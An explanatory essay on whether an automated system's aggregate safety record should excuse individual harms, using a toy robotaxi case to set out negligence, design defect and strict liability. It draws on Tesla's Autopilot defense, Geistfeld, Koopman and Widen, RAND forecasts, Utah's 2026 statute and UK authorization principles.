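# Aggregate safety statistics as a defense in individual AI harm cases

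## The defense and the legal questions it is meant to answer

In the aggregate defense, the maker of an automated system that has hurt somebody argues that the incident is excused because the system causes less harm across all its use than people do at the same task. The defense compares the system's aggregate safety record with a human benchmark. The aggregate safety record is the rate of harm the system causes across all its use, such as injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmark is the rate of harm people cause at the same task in comparable conditions. A maker of medical software could argue this way about scans, or a chatbot developer about conversations, but most real cases concern cars.

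Tesla has made this defense bluntly. Its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. Tesla replied to a Washington Post article on Autopilot crashes, first on X in December 2023 and then on its own website. In *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), the company called it "morally indefensible not to make these systems available" to more people, because it believed the data showed that they saved lives. It also said that anecdotes from plaintiffs' lawyers were no substitute for "billions of miles of data". Its main comparison was between one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 652,000 miles for American driving generally. At the time, Tesla was being sued over the death of a woman named Benavides in one of the disputed crashes.

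In the same post, Tesla also pointed out that the driver in that crash was pressing the accelerator to hold 60 miles per hour where Autopilot had limited the car to 45, and that he ran a stop sign. This argument is separate from the aggregate defense, which relies on the mileage figures. If it is a good answer to the lawsuit, it would be just as good if Autopilot's overall record were terrible. The two arguments are easy to confuse, and readers who come to blame the driver may mistakenly think they were persuaded by the mileage figures.

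### Forty injuries instead of a hundred

Suppose the human-driven taxis in a city injure 100 people a year. A company replaces them with automated taxis that cover the same 20 million miles on the same streets, and the new fleet injures 40. Nobody disputes either figure. One of the 40, a pedestrian hit in a crosswalk, sues the company.

The company replies that the city now has 60 fewer injured people every year. It argues that no fleet can eliminate injuries in traffic, so a court that treats every remaining injury as wrongdoing is in effect telling companies not to make the swap. This argument reflects a serious worry about incentives. *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (Marchant and Lindor, 2012) cites a federal study of 5,471 crashes in which a vehicle problem was the primary cause of only 130, while driver error accounted for the great majority.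 If injuries in the toy city followed the same proportions, the makers of the old taxis would have faced claims over two or three of the 100 injuries. The maker of the new fleet may face claims over all 40. Injuries would fall by more than half, but claims against the manufacturer could rise more than tenfold. Marchant and Lindor therefore feared that liability could keep a safer product off the road.

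The pedestrian answers that she is suing over one taxi and does not object to the fleet, and that whatever the other 60 people gained did not pay her hospital bill. The taxi's log shows that its sensors detected her three seconds before the impact and that it did not brake. An attentive driver would have braked, and the taxi would have too if the company had installed a software fix that its engineers had already written. The fix is an untaken precaution, meaning a specific safety measure that the defendant could have taken and did not.

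She can also point out that the 40 people need not come from among the 100, which the totals do not show. If all 40 would have been hurt under the old taxis anyway, the change spared 60 people and left nobody worse off. If none of them would have been, it spared 100 and injured 40 who would otherwise have been unharmed. The company's figures are the same in both cases. With an overlap of *k* people, the fleet spares 100 − *k* and newly injures 40 − *k*, and the difference is always 60. New victims are not in themselves a sign of unfairness, since everyone's risk may have fallen and different people may have been hurt by chance. But if the new taxis are very good at avoiding other cars and mediocre at crosswalks, pedestrians as a group may face more danger than before. That would be a risk transfer, a change that lowers total harm but raises the risk for some people.

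### A rate and an event

The fleet's injury rate is two per million miles (40 injuries over 20 million miles), against a human benchmark of five. The lawsuit concerns what one taxi did in the seconds before it hit one person. Very different sets of events can produce the same rate. The company would report two injuries per million miles whether all 40 people stepped out from behind parked vans, too late for any driver to stop, or were in marked crosswalks when the taxis drove through red lights.

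In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, gives an extreme case of this kind. He imagines that American road deaths drop from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every one of the 10,000 is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, killed by an automated car that was speeding and ran a red light. He does not expect anything like this to happen, but the example shows that someone can know the total without knowing how the deaths happened or whether anyone could easily have prevented them.

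The distinction matters because a plaintiff in an American civil suit must normally prove their case by a "preponderance of the evidence". The Ninth Circuit's *Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for jurors in federal courts, defines this as "more probably true than not true", which people often translate as anything above 50 percent. A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof, beyond a reasonable doubt. A company must also meet the preponderance standard on any defense for which it carries the burden of proof.

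In the toy case, the more-likely-than-not standard applies to claims about the pedestrian's own crash. The fleet's 60 percent figure measures how far injuries fell across the city. It is easy to mistake for the probability that this taxi drove carefully on the day, which would then exceed 50 percent, but that probability could be anywhere from close to zero to close to one.

### Negligence, defect and strict liability

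The pedestrian's claim falls under tort law, which provides remedies for harm caused by wrongful or injurious conduct. She can sue on more than one legal theory, and the safety record is relevant to each in a different way.

Negligence is the failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. A textbook example is a motorist who kills someone while looking at a phone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed her a duty, that the defendant breached it, that she suffered an injury of a kind the courts recognize, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough to justify holding the defendant responsible.

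Because the taxi has no human driver, it is unclear whose care a court should examine. If the court looks at the engineers, the safety record is some evidence in the company's favor, since people who tested a system and had good reason to expect far fewer injuries have done at least part of what reasonable people would do. The court could instead treat the taxi as a driver and ask whether a human who drove that way would have been negligent. The record helps much less with that question, because a driver who fails to brake for a visible pedestrian has been careless even if he drove well last year.

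Her other option is a products liability claim. Against an automated vehicle, this would usually allege a design defect, meaning that the design makes the product unreasonably dangerous under the applicable legal test. A product can also be defective because of a manufacturing error or inadequate warnings. American states use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, jurors consider how safe a reasonable consumer would expect the product to be. Under the risk-utility test, they weigh the design's dangers against its benefits and the alternatives. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted the consumer expectations test in favor of risk-utility.

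The best-known statement of the risk-utility test is in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a group of legal experts whose work many courts follow. Under this rule, reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". The pedestrian would point to the software fix as the alternative design. The company would like to point to the old taxis, but these are not obviously an alternative design for the new one. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a chainsaw whose trigger guard may be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard.

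Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless. Products liability is nominally strict. The older Restatement rule, reprinted by CALI and adopted by the great majority of states, applies even when the seller took "all possible care". But the plaintiff still has to show a defect, and deciding whether a design is defective usually means deciding whether it was reasonable. Marchant and Lindor conclude that in practice the strict standard has moved close to negligence. A purer form would also drop the defect requirement, so the company would pay because its taxi hit the plaintiff. The aggregate defense would not answer such a claim, since nobody is alleging fault. A good record would still reduce the company's payments, because it would pay 40 people instead of 100.

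### What a good record might excuse

Whether the record "excuses" the crash is therefore several questions, which different people decide.

| What the record might excuse | Who decides | The decision in the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Fault for the incident | Judge or jury | Whether the company or its taxi fell short of reasonable care, or the design was defective |
| The duty to compensate | Judge or jury, or a legislature that sets up a fund | Whether the company pays for her injuries, at fault or not |
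| Punitive damages | Judge or jury, within legal limits | Whether the company behaved badly enough to owe a further sum as punishment |
| A recall or suspension | Safety regulator | Whether the company must repair the taxis or take them off the road |
| Moral blame | Anyone | Whether the company wronged her |
| The decision to deploy | The company, and a licensing authority where there is one | Whether it was right to put the taxis on the road at all |

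One can consistently accept the defense in some rows and reject it in others. The safety record is most relevant to the decision to deploy, because whoever makes that decision is choosing between two totals of harm and cannot know who the victims will be. In 2017 an ethics commission of the German transport ministry wrote that automated driving should be licensed only if it promised less harm than human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks." The condition that a system cause less total harm than the human activity it replaces is usually called positive risk balance. Koopman and the law professor William Widen accept it as necessary, but in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) they deny that it is sufficient, partly because a system can meet it while still transferring risk or driving negligently in particular cases.

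Hardly anyone doubts that vaccines should be given, but their benefit to the public has not cancelled the claims of the people they hurt. Marchant and Lindor cite a Missouri appeals court that upheld an $8.5 million verdict for a person who contracted paralytic polio from an oral polio vaccine. However, suits against vaccine makers became so frequent that Congress passed a law in 1986 to limit liability for childhood vaccines.

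A company's sincere and successful effort to reduce injuries seems relevant to punitive damages, which depend on the defendant's conduct. It does not affect compensation, which depends on the victim's loss. Some judges have drawn roughly this distinction. In suits over all-terrain vehicles, according to Marchant and Lindor, courts generally excluded manufacturers' evidence that other recreational vehicles were as risky, but allowed it as an argument against punitive damages where the plaintiff had brought up accident statistics first. Koopman and Widen see the same distinction in the treatment of human drivers. Forty years of perfect driving do not excuse a crash that a driver causes by running a red light drunk, though a clean record may reduce the penalty. In much ordinary moral blame, too, a good record probably changes what people think of the driver more than what they think of the act.

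The defense is least suited to recalls. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, acts when a vehicle breaks a federal standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. It has not historically weighed a vehicle's net effect on safety, so a good average does not protect a company from this kind of inquiry. This approach can also help manufacturers, because a bad average does not by itself trigger an inquiry. Koopman notes in his essay that the most dangerous car on the market can escape a recall if nobody can trace its crashes to a specific pattern.

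### Three views of the pedestrian's case

Some writers would judge the system by its whole record. In their view, the company is not at fault for the crash if the fleet is safe enough overall and the taxi was working as designed. Others would judge the incident by what a careful person would have done, so the pedestrian wins if such a person would have braked. A third position, represented by Abraham and Rabin, is to allow the system but have manufacturers finance compensation for injuries from highly automated vehicles, without requiring proof of a defect.

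The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the right comparison. Defenders of the whole-record view have to explain how a rate can settle anything about one event, and they have to trust figures that companies often compile themselves. The choice of comparison matters because the fleet looks excellent compared with the old taxis but needlessly risky compared with the same taxi with the braking fix. Those who would compensate every victim can avoid most of these questions, but they have to justify making a company pay when it may have done nothing wrong. They also have to answer Marchant and Lindor's worry that the cost will discourage a safer product.

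People who agree to compare the system with human drivers must still choose which drivers. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, quoted in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025), requires authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The 100 injuries in the toy city came from all its taxi drivers, including those who were tired or on their phones. If careful and competent drivers would have injured only 30 people over the same miles, the fleet, which injured 40, would fall short of the British standard even though it injured far fewer people than the drivers it replaced.

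## First view: judge the system by its whole record

After an ordinary crash, a court asks what the driver saw, how fast he was going, and whether he could have stopped. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that when an automated car crashes although its system was functioning as designed, the court should instead look at performance data for the whole fleet, regardless of the circumstances of the particular crash. Every car in the fleet runs the same operating system, so in effect they all have the same driver.

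Much of this idea's appeal comes from the contrast with human drivers. A driver who fails to brake for a pedestrian has usually driven worse than he normally does, and courts look for lapses of that kind in negligence cases. Software that fails to brake would probably do much the same again in any car in the fleet, given the same sensor readings, so its failure isn't a lapse. It then seems more sensible to ask whether anyone should have put this software on the road, and one crash is a very small sample for answering that.

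Geistfeld proposes that a manufacturer has met its duty to make the driving software reasonably safe if testing before sale shows that the fleet performs at least twice as safely as conventional vehicles. The toy fleet would meet this threshold because it is 2.5 times as safe as the old taxis. The factor of two also leaves room for error. If the testers had overstated the human crash rate by half, a system that scored exactly twice as safe would still be safer than human drivers.

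The proposal is stricter than the defense Tesla made, because the evidence has to exist before the cars go on sale. A company could not release a system and then use a good record built up on public roads to excuse the early crashes.

### What the manufacturer would still owe

A manufacturer whose system passed the test would still have to warn buyers that a fully functioning system will sometimes crash, and give them an idea of how often. Geistfeld would do this with insurance prices, according to *Where Tech Meets Tort* (Pankey, 2023), a survey of his proposal. Because a fleet's driving is uniform and therefore predictable, insurers can set one risk-adjusted annual premium for the whole fleet, and the manufacturer would disclose that premium before the sale. A buyer who saw a premium of $400 for one car and $900 for another could use them to compare the cars' risks.

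But the pedestrian in the toy case never bought a car or received a warning. To protect bystanders, Geistfeld instead requires manufacturers to treat them and customers equally when designing the vehicle. A company that made its passengers safer by endangering pedestrians (a risk transfer) could still lose an ordinary negligence suit.

Under Geistfeld's scheme, a manufacturer would remain liable for crashes that result from:

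- hardware that malfunctions, under strict liability;
- programming errors, also under strict liability;
- hacking by outsiders, under strict liability with a caveat;
- a design that is not reasonably safe, or inadequate warnings;
- unequal treatment of customers and bystanders;
- a breach of the federal safety rules that he wants regulators to adopt.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) would issue those rules. Pankey notes that a manufacturer cannot now find out how many miles of testing are enough, or how many of those miles should be in cities rather than on freeways. Geistfeld wants the agency to answer such questions through public rulemaking. Compliance would then satisfy the corresponding tort duties in most states and override conflicting claims in the rest.

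Pankey would also require software updates when safety problems come to light after sale. In his example, an automated Lexus that never encountered a black cat on black pavement during testing hits one months later. Lexus would have to fix the software and send the fix to every car.

In the toy case, the company would probably have broken the update rule by leaving the braking fix uninstalled, so the pedestrian could win even though the fleet comfortably passes the twice-as-safe test. The most developed version of the whole-record view therefore does not clearly favor the company.

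The importance of fleet data also depends on what courts count as a programming error. Marchant and Lindor expected that when an automated vehicle malfunctioned, the cause would usually be "a programming error or system failure". If courts classified crashes that way, strict liability would cover most of them and fleet data would seldom matter. But a court could also call the taxi's failure to brake the normal performance of an imperfect system, and then nearly everything would depend on fleet data. This distinction is harder to make for software that learns from examples, because no engineer wrote a rule for this pedestrian that the software could have broken.

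### Why not ask what a human would have done?

Gerhard Wagner, a German law professor, defends a similar test in the essay *Robot Liability* (2019). He would judge whether a design is defective by the accidents the system as a whole causes across all its use. He rejects a crash-by-crash comparison with human drivers because people and machines fail in different situations. An automated car does not get drunk or look at a phone, but it may mishandle a rare event that any person would have understood at once.

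Suppose that in the toy city only 10 of the fleet's 40 victims would also have been hurt under the old taxis. The new fleet has then spared 90 people and injured 30 whom human drivers would have avoided. A court that asked in each case whether a human would have done better would find against the company in 30 of its 40 crashes, even though the fleet had cut injuries by more than half. The 90 people it spared would never appear in court, because they would have no injury to sue over.

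This is a good objection to treating every such crash as proof that the system should not be on the road, but a less persuasive reason to deny the 30 people a claim. They are the ones the change made worse off, and they were hurt because machines fail differently from humans.

### The cost of waiting

People who hold the whole-record view also worry about the deaths that could result if safer cars arrive late. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compares allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Under all the conditions they explored, waiting led to a similar or higher number of deaths in the long run, with more than half a million additional deaths in some cases.

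RAND ran a model of autonomous cars through 500 scenarios, varying such things as how fast people buy the cars and how fast the cars improve. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of American driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then account for 80 percent of driving after only 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

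The gap is 520,000 lives over a 20-year delay, or about 26,000 for each year. By the same arithmetic, if fear of lawsuits delayed the technology by even a few months, thousands more people would die. Someone who believes this can sympathize with the pedestrian and still think courts should not create that fear to get her bills paid.

These were forecasts, and their starting date has already failed. By the time Pankey wrote, NHTSA expected that consumers would be able to buy fully automated cars in 2025 at the earliest. The model also assumes that cars improve mainly by driving more miles in more varied conditions, which is why early release does so well. If developers can learn as much from simulation or from small supervised fleets, waiting costs less. Kalra herself did not recommend release at 10 percent. She thought a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and that the right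 threshold was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was president of an automated-vehicle company at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the company had any influence on the report.)

More importantly for the aggregate defense, Kalra and Groves modelled the date of release but not liability. RAND lists crash liability among the other issues that will affect when the cars reach the market. Using the RAND figures against the pedestrian therefore also requires an estimate of how long lawsuits like hers would delay deployment.

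### The argument in steps

Put together from these writers, the case for the aggregate defense runs roughly as follows.

1. All the cars in a fleet share one driving system, so the thing to judge is how that system behaves across all the situations it meets.
2. No such system can avoid every crash.
3. A system is reasonably safe if good evidence shows that it causes much less harm than human drivers do (half as much, for Geistfeld).
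4. If a reasonably safe system was working as designed, and the manufacturer gave adequate warnings, a crash it causes is part of the risk that remains in any reasonable design.
5. A manufacturer should not be liable for that remaining risk, because it has done nothing wrong.
6. Making it liable anyway would delay a technology that saves lives.

The point about delay is separate from the rest. Someone could think the company did wrong and still want to protect it to speed up deployment, as one might with a vaccine maker. Someone could also reject the point about delay and still consider the company blameless. Advocates tend to combine the two, answering doubts about fault with claims about lives and vice versa, which makes their case look stronger than it is.

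### From a safe fleet to an excused crash

Most of the trouble is in the inference from "the system is reasonably safe" to "this crash is part of the risk that remains", though it works well in some cases. Suppose the company could make its taxis brake more readily, which would spare five pedestrians a year but injure eight more people when following cars hit the taxis from behind. The company decides against it. One of the five sues and says, correctly, that an attentive driver would have braked for her. If the company then changes the setting, one of the eight can sue the next year over a taxi that braked for no good reason. Each plaintiff can point to a human who would have done better at that moment, and the company will have wronged somebody whichever setting it picks. It seems fair to excuse the company for the pedestrian's injury, since the same choice protected a larger number of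 other people.

The original toy case is different because nothing suggests that installing the braking fix would have hurt anyone. The fleet's lower injury rate compared with the old taxis does not explain why the company left the fix out. To show that a crash was unavoidable, the company would have to compare its system with the same system plus the fix, and the human benchmark does not include that comparison.

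The law professor Alexander Lemann argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Technological Progress, and the Scope Problem in Products Liability* (2019) that the history of car litigation also counts against this defense. Courts have generally declined to hold older, more dangerous cars defective merely for lacking the latest safety features. They have also declined to give newer cars immunity for being safer overall. Lemann accepts that this can produce inefficient results. He thinks products liability exists to give redress to people wronged by defective products, and that the relative safety of automated vehicles should therefore have no bearing on whether manufacturers are liable.

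Someone who shares Geistfeld's view could reply that he never proposed to excuse everything, and that the update rule and strict liability for programming errors would together cover the worst cases. They could also doubt that courts can reliably judge the software's design. After almost any crash, an expert can find some change to the software that would have prevented it, and can testify that the change was cheap. The jury meets the injured pedestrian but not the eight people the change would have injured, because nobody knows who they are. If a specialist agency sets a threshold in advance, courts don't have to redesign the software one crash at a time, and manufacturers know what they have to achieve.

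This reply has some force, because side effects in driving software are hard to trace, especially for a jury. But a fixed threshold weakens the incentive to improve safety once a manufacturer has met it. A fleet that replaces drivers who injured 100 people a year reaches Geistfeld's standard at 50 injuries. Reducing injuries further, to 40 or even 20, gives the manufacturer no more protection against design claims. The update rule would restore some of the incentive, and so would disclosing the insurance premium, since buyers prefer cheaper insurance. Whether they would restore enough of it probably depends on how closely the regulator watches.

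### Does liability delay the technology?

The history of childhood vaccines suggests that the worry about lawsuits has some basis, but the evidence for automated cars is thinner. Geistfeld was mostly concerned about uncertainty, because state laws vary and a manufacturer cannot easily predict what it will owe across the national market. Pankey supports Geistfeld's proposed regulations but doubts that uncertainty about liability is the main cause of delay, and suggests that cost, tolerance for risk and bad publicity also contribute.

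The examples she gives tend to support her. In December 2020, Uber announced the sale of its 1,200-person automated-driving unit. One of its test cars had killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, and observers attributed the sale to a combination of financial losses, public perception and risk tolerance. Meanwhile, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was carrying passengers without human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco, although regulators had adopted no rules resembling Geistfeld's. Some leading manufacturers had volunteered to accept liability for crashes their automated vehicles caused, to show customers that they trusted the technology.

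Cruise control is an older example. Marchant and Lindor report dozens of suits alleging that it made cars accelerate unexpectedly. Plaintiffs often won, and an Oregon jury awarded one of them $375,000. Manufacturers kept selling cruise control anyway and later added versions that keep a safe distance from the car ahead. This doesn't prove that liability has no effect. A small company may give up where Alphabet would continue, and nobody can count the products that companies never made because their lawyers advised against them. Still, anyone who claims that liability leads to deaths by delaying safer products needs to estimate the length of the delay, and neither Geistfeld nor RAND does.

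If the average injury cost $100,000, the old taxis in the toy city would have caused $10 million of losses a year and the new ones $4 million. A company that paid for every injury would therefore have less to cover than the old drivers and their insurers did. It could recover the $4 million by charging 20 cents more a mile. This liability would slow deployment only if customers refused to pay the increase or verdicts far exceeded the actual losses.

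### Utah writes the defense into law

Utah has adopted something close to the aggregate defense by statute. The Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026), or S.B. 292, changed the state's rules on product defects in automated driving systems and capped awards for noneconomic loss, such as pain and suffering. According to the Daily Herald's *Utah lawmakers approve legal framework for driverless cars hoping to attract companies*, a plaintiff who claims a defect has two things to prove. One is that the company could have used a reasonable alternative design. The other is that, across large-scale use, the vehicle injures more people than human drivers do when they carry out the same tasks.

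If that account is right, the pedestrian in the toy case would lose her defect claim despite the braking fix, because the fleet injured fewer people than human drivers had.

It is less clear who has to prove the comparison. The legislature's summary of the bill mentions a new "affirmative defense", which the defendant ordinarily has to prove, and PolicyRisk's *Utah S.B. 292* also describes lower overall injuries as a defense. The burden of proof would matter because companies hold most of the data about their fleets, and a plaintiff who had to prove a fleet's injury rate might fail only because she could not get the figures.

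The Utah Legislature set the law to take effect on May 6, 2026. PolicyRisk reports that the law's special protections, which also include a ban on punitive damages and a shield against some negligence claims, expire on July 1, 2030. Utah has in effect begun a four-year trial of the whole-record view, with a weaker safety requirement than Geistfeld's. The fleet must injure fewer people than human drivers do, while Geistfeld would require it to cause at most half as much harm as they do.

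Other legislators have been more cautious. Mondaq's *Self Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations* describes the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, which would make manufacturers submit detailed safety cases to NHTSA but would not protect those who complied from ordinary lawsuits. The Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026) covers the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. Its stated aims include "reasonable certainty in the allocation of liability", which Geistfeld also sought. In Missouri, lawmakers considered bills to assign liability for both product defects and negligent operation. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, told them in *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* that such legislation was premature and unnecessary.

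Even people who want a fleet-level threshold disagree widely about where to set it. In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people whose relatives had been killed or seriously injured in crashes, proposed that automated vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full-scale commercial deployment. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* discusses the proposal. Ten times safer means 90 percent less harm, the strictest of the policies Kalra and Groves warned against.

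| Threshold | Harm compared with human drivers | What a system gains by meeting it | The toy fleet (60 percent less harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early release in *The Enemy of Good* | 10 percent less | Sale to the public | Passes |
| Utah's 2026 law | Any amount less | Protection from defect claims, until 2030 | Passes |
| Geistfeld | 50 percent less | Its design counts as reasonably safe | Passes, if tests before sale showed it |
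| Families for Safe Streets | 90 percent less | Full-scale commercial deployment | Fails |

If a system caused 30 percent less harm than human drivers, keeping it off the road would lead to more deaths in the long run, by Kalra and Groves's estimate. But the system would not meet Geistfeld's standard, so its manufacturer could face a design claim after any crash it caused.

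## Second view: judge the incident by what a careful person would have done

Koopman and Widen imagine an automated car whose manufacturer has invited the owner to recline his seat and sleep. While he is asleep, the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk. If the owner had been driving, a court would probably find him negligent without much argument, because a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse is automatically considered negligent, a rule called negligence per se. Koopman and Widen would hold the computer driver to the same standard and make the manufacturer liable.

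The car's record does not affect this judgment. They write that someone who saves a thousand lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide", and they apply the same rule to a computer driver that halves the death rate. A driver owes care to each person on each occasion, and being careful around other people does not satisfy that duty. They accept that a legislature could override tort law for computer drivers, as Utah has since partly done, but doubt the public would welcome the result after a crash like this one.

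A claim about the driving is also simpler to bring than a claim about the design. The pedestrian in the toy case would need expert witnesses to show that the braking fix was a reasonable alternative design. She could start proving that the taxi drove badly with its log, which shows that it detected her for three seconds without braking. Koopman and Widen favor negligence claims for everyday crashes partly because they cost less to resolve.

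Their standard is harsh on a company that must choose between a braking setting that injures five pedestrians and one that injures eight other people, because the company is at fault either way. But the company still has a financial reason to choose the safer setting. If it must pay for every injury and the injuries are about equally serious, the setting that injures five people costs less.

The standard can also be too lenient toward a machine. Suppose a taxi's sensors detect a pedestrian in dark clothes well before any human could see her, but the taxi still doesn't brake in time. A careful human would have hit her too, so under this standard the taxi did not drive negligently. She would instead need to claim that the taxi's design was defective, which Koopman and Widen would still allow.

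### What the public will think, and who is at fault

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman also predicts how the public will react to crashes, which is separate from the legal argument. He expects people to judge each dramatic crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves, and to give a company essentially no credit for the crashes its cars prevented. He doubts that the public would forgive even 40 road deaths a year if all of them were horrifying and no human driver would have caused them.

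Koopman could be right about this even if the public is wrong about fault. He lists some reasons to distrust the public's judgments: most drivers think they are above average, hindsight makes crashes look avoidable, and newspaper readers don't apply a burden of proof. A court that applies the negligence standard properly asks what a careful person would have done with the information available at the time, and the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant fell short of that. Someone could also accept Koopman and Widen's legal argument and still expect the public to become more forgiving, which Koopman thinks might happen if robotaxis prove to be 10 or 100 times safer than human drivers.

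### What else a total leaves out

Koopman and Widen would still use aggregate statistics. They would require a computer driver to do better than human drivers both on the crashes it causes and on all crashes. The second requirement matters because a fleet that brakes for no visible reason may be in twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers without ever being legally at fault. But they object to using net risk as the only measure, for several reasons.

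A good overall crash rate can hide a feature that makes driving more dangerous. Suppose older cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and adding automatic emergency braking cuts this to 80. The manufacturer then adds a self-driving feature, and crashes rise to 90. The company can truthfully advertise 10 percent fewer crashes than the older cars, although its customers would have 11 percent fewer crashes if they left the feature off. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite a 2023 analysis by Noah Goodall, which estimated that early adopters of one automation feature crashed 11 percent more often with it on than with it off. A comparison with American driving in general, like Tesla's main one, could not detect such an effect.

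The cars in a fleet can also all fail together. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but a faulty software update or a large power cut could affect hundreds of automated cars within minutes. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that many of Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a mass power outage in December 2025, and the company had to suspend service. A safety record from ordinary days is little help in predicting an event like that.

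Koopman and Widen also argued that nobody could yet measure robotaxis' effect on road deaths, the total that matters most. Americans drive about 74 million miles for each road death, and when they wrote, robotaxi companies had covered perhaps one to three million miles each. That objection has weakened as fleets have grown, but more slowly for deaths than for injuries. By January 2025 Waymo had reached 56.7 million miles without a human driver, a distance over which average American drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death.

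Finally, a company can protect its reputation by letting a human take the blame. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, federal investigators faulted the inattentive test driver and the company's safety culture. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, but prosecutors never charged the company.

### Careful and competent drivers

British law uses a careful driver as the benchmark for allowing automated cars on the road. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

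The second condition is close to positive risk balance. The first is usually harder to meet because the average includes careless and drunk drivers, as the Department for Transport notes in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles. A fleet could still meet the first condition and fail the second if it attracted a lot of extra traffic. If careful drivers in the toy city would injure 1.5 people per million miles, new taxis with the same injury rate would injure about as many people as the old taxis if they drove 67 million miles instead of 20 million.

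The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Too few automated cars run in Britain to produce meaningful figures, local collision data are unreliable, and the results would arrive after the decision to authorize. The draft instead sets out ten principles, most of them about behavior. A vehicle should predict hazards as well as respond to them, adapt to road conditions, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Where a developer compares its system with human drivers, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

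Machines fail in different situations from people, as Wagner observed, so a car could pass every behavioral test an examiner thought of and still mishandle a situation no examiner would think to include. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers, but this doesn't quite follow. The Act's annual monitoring requirement should catch some failures like this, but only after they happen.

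The advantage of a behavioral standard over an injury rate is that people can apply it to a single crash. The department says its principles could help the government judge whether a particular collision met the standard, and whether to impose a sanction. The Act applies nearly the same test to people. Someone who has just taken back control from the car must drive as one would expect of a "careful and competent driver in the circumstances". However, the department's principles govern authorization and do not decide whether an injured pedestrian gets compensation.

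No vehicle has had to meet this standard yet. The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, according to the government's announcement, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the government intends to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, depending on the outcome. The government cannot authorize any vehicle under the Act until both Houses approve the statement.

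### Can other people's gains cancel her claim?

The moral argument for the second view starts from the fact that the pedestrian and the people the fleet spared are different people. She was entitled to careful driving from the taxi. The people who were spared cannot give up that entitlement for her, and the company cannot meet its duty to her by protecting them.

American employment law contains a close parallel. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), four Black state employees sued after failing a written test they had to pass to be considered for promotion. About 54 percent of Black candidates passed, compared with nearly 80 percent of white candidates. The state then promoted 23 percent of its Black candidates and 13.5 percent of its white ones, and argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense. The Supreme Court rejected the defense by five votes to four. The law protected individual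 employees, so the state could not excuse an unfair barrier to some Black candidates by treating other Black candidates well.

The company is making Connecticut's argument, with the taxi's failure to brake in place of the written test and the fleet's injury rate in place of the bottom line. The analogy is imperfect because the Court was interpreting a statute that expressly protects "any individual", whereas negligence law requires reasonable care, and deciding what is reasonable can involve weighing one person's safety against another's. Connecticut could also still have won by showing that the test measured something the job required. The taxi company's equivalent would be to show that braking for this pedestrian would have endangered other people.

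The employees in *Teal* also relied on a group statistic, the pass rate on the written test. They objected to the state's use of an overall figure, and the Court agreed that the relevant figure was the one for the stage that had excluded them. A pedestrian could similarly ask for the fleet's injury rate in crosswalks. The case is therefore good authority against offsetting one person's loss with another's gain, but it does not support the idea that group figures are irrelevant.

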